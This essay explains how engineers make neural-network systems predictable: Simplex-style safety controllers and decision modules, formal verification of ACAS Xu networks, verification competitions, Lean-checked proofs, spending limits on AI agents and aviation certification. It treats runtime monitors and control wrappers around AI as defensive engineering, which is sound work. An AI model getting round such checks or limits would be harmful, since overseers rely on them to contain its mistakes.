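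People also use explanations to learn from errors. After the Lion Air crash, investigators could trace the nose-down commands to the sensor and the program that relied on it. With a network, engineers can collect the failures, train it again and check that it now handles them, but they may not know whether they have fixed the cause or only the failures they found. But a correction to the AI surgeon reaches every copy, whereas a lesson that one human surgeon learns may never reach the others. Explanations also prevent further accidents only if someone acts on them in time. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, less than five months after the first, and killed 157 people.

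### When the argument goes through

The argument can succeed for a system like Hinton's surgeon. A hospital needs a trial that compares the system with the best treatment its own patients could otherwise get, with separate results for the groups most likely to do badly. It has to use the system only for the kinds of case covered by the trial, and test it again after every significant change. It also has to be able to detect failures before the system has treated too many people, and have surgeons ready to take over. The people who bear the risk should know about it and be able to refuse. If the hospital can meet these conditions, and no readable system does nearly as well, the lack of an explanation is a poor reason to reject a system that would prevent more deaths.

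An agent with free access to the internet doesn't meet these conditions, however well it does its task, because its mistakes can affect people outside the test who had no chance to refuse. In the Australian case, nobody told those people for months. A parole system might meet the conditions about accuracy and still be unacceptable, because the prisoner can't choose another judge and needs to know the reasons for a decision in order to appeal it.

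How closely a person checks the system's decisions also matters. In 2025, Blackman reviewed the arguments about explanation in medicine and found a strong case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. A doctor who can check a suggested diagnosis with a blood test has less need to know how the system reached it.

The conditions can be looser for a patient who has no good alternative. If her tumour will kill her without treatment and no human surgeon can operate on it, even a 50 per cent chance that a shared flaw will make the AI fail leaves her with a 45 per cent chance of a cure.

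## Building predictable systems from unpredictable parts

The owner of a spam filter could use a network with a billion weights and still be certain that no message from her address book will go to the spam folder. She needs only one line of ordinary code that delivers those messages before they reach the network, and she doesn't have to understand any of the weights. A small drawback is that spam from a friend's hacked account will now reach her.

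Engineers have tried several ways to combine a neural network's abilities with guarantees about how a system will behave. They surround the network with a simple program that limits what it can do, prove properties of the network itself, or have a network write a program or proof that ordinary software then checks. If one of these methods works for a task, people can have at least some of the network's power without giving up predictability where it matters.

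### A simple controller in reserve

The best-known design for limiting a controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes its parts. A complex controller, which may be a trained network, performs well but is too complicated to verify. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively and prove safe. Both compute a command from the same sensor readings. A decision module normally passes on the complex controller's command but switches to the safety controller if the machine is about to leave a safe range.

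Engineers certify the decision module and the safety controller in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains. They don't have to certify the network, or repeat the certification when someone retrains it.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the decision with a car driving straight at a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can save it. The decision module therefore has to check whether the car could still stop. At speed v, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the car needs a distance of

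v²/(2a).

Suppose a is 8 metres per second squared and the car is doing 20 metres per second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The network outputs a command to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. That would take the car about 2 metres closer to the wall and raise its speed to 20.3 metres per second, from which it would need 25.8 metres to stop. If the wall is 30 metres away, the module allows the command, because 28 metres would be left. If the wall is 27 metres away, only 25 metres would be left, so the module brakes at once and the car stops with 2 metres to spare.

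The module allows a command only if the car can still stop before the wall after carrying it out, and otherwise it brakes. So if the car can stop in time at the start, it never hits the wall, whatever the network outputs.

This proof assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the brakes achieve the deceleration used in the formula. If a wet road cut a to 5, the same car would hit the wall at about 41 kilometres an hour. An engineer can plan for this by using 5 in the formula, but the car will then keep 40 metres from the wall at its original speed even on dry roads, and lose some of the performance that made the network attractive.

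The unpredictable controller can also be a person. The designers of Auto GCAS, a system that takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, did not need a theory of how pilots behave. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the impending crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

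Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safety controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, so the machine can lose all the network's abilities after a single bad command. They let the network take over again and retrain it to make fewer unsafe choices. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that switches back from the safety controller once the machine is safe and stable.

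Sometimes the only good safety controller is too complicated to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace proving in advance that the controller is safe with checks while the machine is running. In one of their case studies, neural networks steering groups of F-16s sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

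All these designs need a safe action to fall back on and a way to tell when to use it. A car can stop and an aircraft can circle, but a surgeon halfway through an operation may have no simple safe action left. A chatbot can always fall back on declining to answer, but nobody has a formula that shows when an answer is about to do harm, the way v²/(2a) gives the distance a car needs to stop.

### From a table to a network to a proof

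Some networks are small enough that people can prove things about them directly. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that computes how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best action for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for the computers in existing aircraft.

Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of five previous instructions and nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network receives the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side. Each has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights, and all 45 together take up less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision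 Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

But simulation can cover only some of the possible encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can cover all of them for certain questions. The user specifies a range of inputs and an output that should never occur, and the program looks for an input in that range that produces it. If it finds one, the user can run the network on that input and see the failure. If it shows that there is none, the network is safe in this respect for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested.

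Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and the output

y = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 1).

Its owner wants to know whether y can exceed 1 when x is between 0 and 3. The first unit never receives a negative number in this range, so it passes on x. If x is at most 1, the second unit outputs zero, so y equals x and can't exceed 1. If x is more than 1, y is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is less than 1. So y doesn't exceed 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x in this range.

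With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Within any one combination the network is a weighted sum, which a standard technique called the simplex method (unrelated to the Simplex architecture) can handle. Reluplex delays choosing between a unit's two cases as long as possible. Katz and colleagues often found that after it had chosen for about a tenth of the units, only one case remained possible for each of the others.

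The researchers tested ten properties, including that the networks never give the all-clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and coming closer. Reluplex took about eight hours in total to prove this for all 42 networks tested. Another proof took 50 hours for a single network, and one property remained undecided. For another property, Reluplex took 11 hours to find a counterexample, in which the network's advice differed from the table's. The researchers planned to correct this by retraining the network.

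The researchers also expected that the all-clear would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow, but in 35 networks it did. They then decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous instruction. The proofs were correct, but the property turned out to be unnecessary.

Katz and colleagues also could not rule out rounding errors in Reluplex's own arithmetic, so even its proofs were not quite certain.

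### Safe instructions and safe flights

Each of these proofs is about a single instruction, but an aircraft follows many instructions in a row. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from near misses to find out whether the aircraft could have started at a safe distance. They made the problem easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that always flies straight. They usually found a near miss within a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the system turned it back into the path.

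Random tests were much worse at finding such cases. When the gap in height between the two aircraft was closing, 150 million simulated encounters produced only about seven near misses.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe for aircraft flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but the system was meant to work from 100 feet per second upwards. They also had to round the measurements before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases. A computer checked 3.7 million of them in 32 minutes. Bak and Tran point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, so they got their guarantee by making the network more like the table it had replaced.

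*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) discusses a design that combines a neural network with a lookup table. A verifier divides the possible situations into boxes and checks whether the network's advice agrees with the table throughout each box. The system can then rely on the table in any box where it doesn't. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explores a way to shrink the table without a network, by storing it as a series of yes-or-no questions that share their repeated parts. If that saved enough space, there would be little reason to use a network here.

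### How far proofs reach in 2026

Verification has become much faster since 2017. When researchers first tried the standard ACAS Xu problems, some took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three programs solved all 186 of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

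Larger networks are harder to verify. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verification is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every network as networks grow. Programs for large networks therefore use shortcuts that never prove anything false but may fail to prove something true. One shortcut is to track only the range of each unit's output. In the small network above, the first unit's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 2, so y is at most 3 − 2 × 0 = 3. This limit is correct but too loose to settle whether y can exceed 1. The best programs split the problem into cases when this happens.

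Networks that recognise photographs are at the edge of what can be verified. Ladner and colleagues describe a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories and was trained specially to make proofs easier. It classified 83.5 per cent of them correctly. For 66.0 per cent, a verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in each colour value would make the answer wrong. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. Ordinary networks get more than 95 per cent of these photographs right, so even this narrow guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy.

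Proofs about language models are more limited still. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt could change the next token in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. At one size of change, the method certified that the next token would stay the same for 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers had to double their estimate of the possible error to avoid false certificates. Doubling was enough in all their tests, but they chose that factor by experiment. Nobody can check every prompt up to a given length. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that people can verify a language model only on sets of inputs with enough structure for a program to handle many at once.

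Verifiers are programs too, and they have bugs. One unfinished entry in the competition gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-place program gave 94, and the winner gave one. If a program reports a counterexample, the judges can run the network on it. But if it reports that it has proved a property, they have to accept the result unless another program finds a counterexample. The organisers eventually want every such result to come with a proof that other software can check.

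### Programs and proofs that networks write

Vibecheck, the program that came second in the competition, is "vibe-coded", meaning its developers had a language model write code from their requests. It solved 3,108 problems in the main part of the contest, 56 fewer than the winner, and the judges found no errors in its answers. They could test it like any other entry, without trusting the model that wrote it.

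Software can also check code before anyone runs it. In 2026 Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, moved from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, rejects ordinary code that might keep using memory after releasing it. Such mistakes cause many crashes and security holes. The compiler applies the same rule whether a person or a language model wrote the code. Rice's theorem rules out a perfect check of this kind for every program, so the compiler also rejects some harmless code. This restricts how people build and gives up a little power.

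The guarantee does not fully cover sections that the programmer marks as "unsafe", and it depends on the compiler being correct. It also doesn't show that the new Bun does what the old one did. But a port has an advantage over most programming jobs, because the old version can serve as the specification. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results, though this checks only the inputs they try.

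Mathematical proofs allow a more complete check. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. A network can search for the proof in a way that nobody can predict or follow, and fail a thousand times first. If the kernel accepts one attempt, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel has no bugs.

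In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The company said the results without formal proofs could contain errors. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of those has to read the whole argument, but for a result with a complete Lean proof, she only has to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

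That check can be harder than it sounds. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives less than zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement (a − b) + b = a is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but in Lean it is false when a is 3 and b is 5, because the left side equals 5. Someone who forgets this could write a valid proof of a statement she didn't intend. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) describes a language model trained to judge whether a formal statement is faithful to its source. Its remaining errors were concentrated in highly structured formal theories. Such a tool can save time, but anyone who relies on it is again trusting a network, for the one step the kernel can't check.

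This arrangement keeps much of a network's power because the search itself can be unpredictable, but it works only for tasks whose result is a program or a proof. A language model can write a better spam filter than the three rules. But if it writes a program that uses hand-made rules to tell beagles from corgis, that program will probably be as poor as the ones people wrote.

### What nobody can specify

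Every guarantee so far is about something that people could state exactly. Bak and Tran defined a near miss as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no time left before they reach the same height. A computer can check whether this happens, even if people disagree about whether 500 feet is the right distance.

No one has a definition like this for good advice. Trainers supply examples instead. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) states that "data is the new specification" and that there is no simple definition of a bug. If a language model tells someone to leave her job, we can't tell whether it has malfunctioned without knowing a lot about her and what she wants.

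One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows how people try to get round this. A chatbot should admit to being a machine when someone asks, however they word the question. The researchers generated rewordings of a question and used a language model to turn each into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether a small network would classify every point in the box correctly. Similar problems about medical questions brought the total to 1,080 boxes. The two best programs proved that every point was classified correctly in 418 of them and found counterexamples in the other 662.

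But even a proof for a box doesn't settle the original question, because the box, though exact, only approximates what people mean by "the same question". Someone may ask in words that fall outside the box, and many points inside it may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that produced the numbers is also unverified.

People can still specify limits on a system whose main task they can't specify. A bank can let an AI agent spend at most £100 a day and pay only the companies on a list, and enforce both rules with a few lines of code outside the network. The agent may still buy the wrong things, but it can't empty the account in a day. Such limits work best for harms that someone can count or list, and they work only if the agent has no other way to reach the money. For a system that gives medical advice, the worst harms come from what it says, and no list could cover every harmful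 answer.

### How aviation treats trained networks

Aviation has some of the strictest rules for software. Its main standard since 2011, DO-178C, requires more evidence the more dangerous a failure would be. For the most critical software, developers have to trace the code back to written requirements and show that their tests exercise every decision in it. A regulator can learn very little about a neural network from this evidence. A few tests could completely cover the code that runs the network, which is a short loop of additions and multiplications, but the network's behaviour depends on thousands of weights that aren't in any requirement.

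Test flights can't supply the missing evidence either. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a failure in commercial aviation counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic as for the radiation machine, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to fly that many hours.

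EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has responded by setting requirements for the training as well as the code. In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a network will operate, show that the training data represent them, and test how well the network handles new cases. It also requires training to end before the system goes into service. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them; EASA left more independent systems for later. In November 2025 it began consulting on more formal rules. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint effort in 2019 to write a matching industry standard, known as ARP6983 or ED-324.

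Proofs about networks can supply some of the evidence. The aerospace company Collins, which has studied such proofs with EASA, gave the verification competition three networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. One kind of problem was to show that errors in a few sensor readings could change the estimate only within set limits. Seven programs solved all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to 17. Such estimates help people plan maintenance and could also help pilots monitor the condition of parts during a flight.

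When nobody can prove enough about a system, regulators have to decide how much other evidence to accept. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose that the US Department of Defense require a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system will do its job without unacceptable risk. They expect some risk to remain, and want the tests repeated as the system or its surroundings change. Such an argument can cover much more than a proof can, but people have to judge what evidence is enough.

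Hobbs and colleagues think keeping a simple safety controller in reserve could make certification possible in the near term, because engineers would not have to design the network to meet traditional safety standards. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the network. Whenever the safety controller has to step in, everyone on board depends on the sensors and on the engineers' model of the aircraft.
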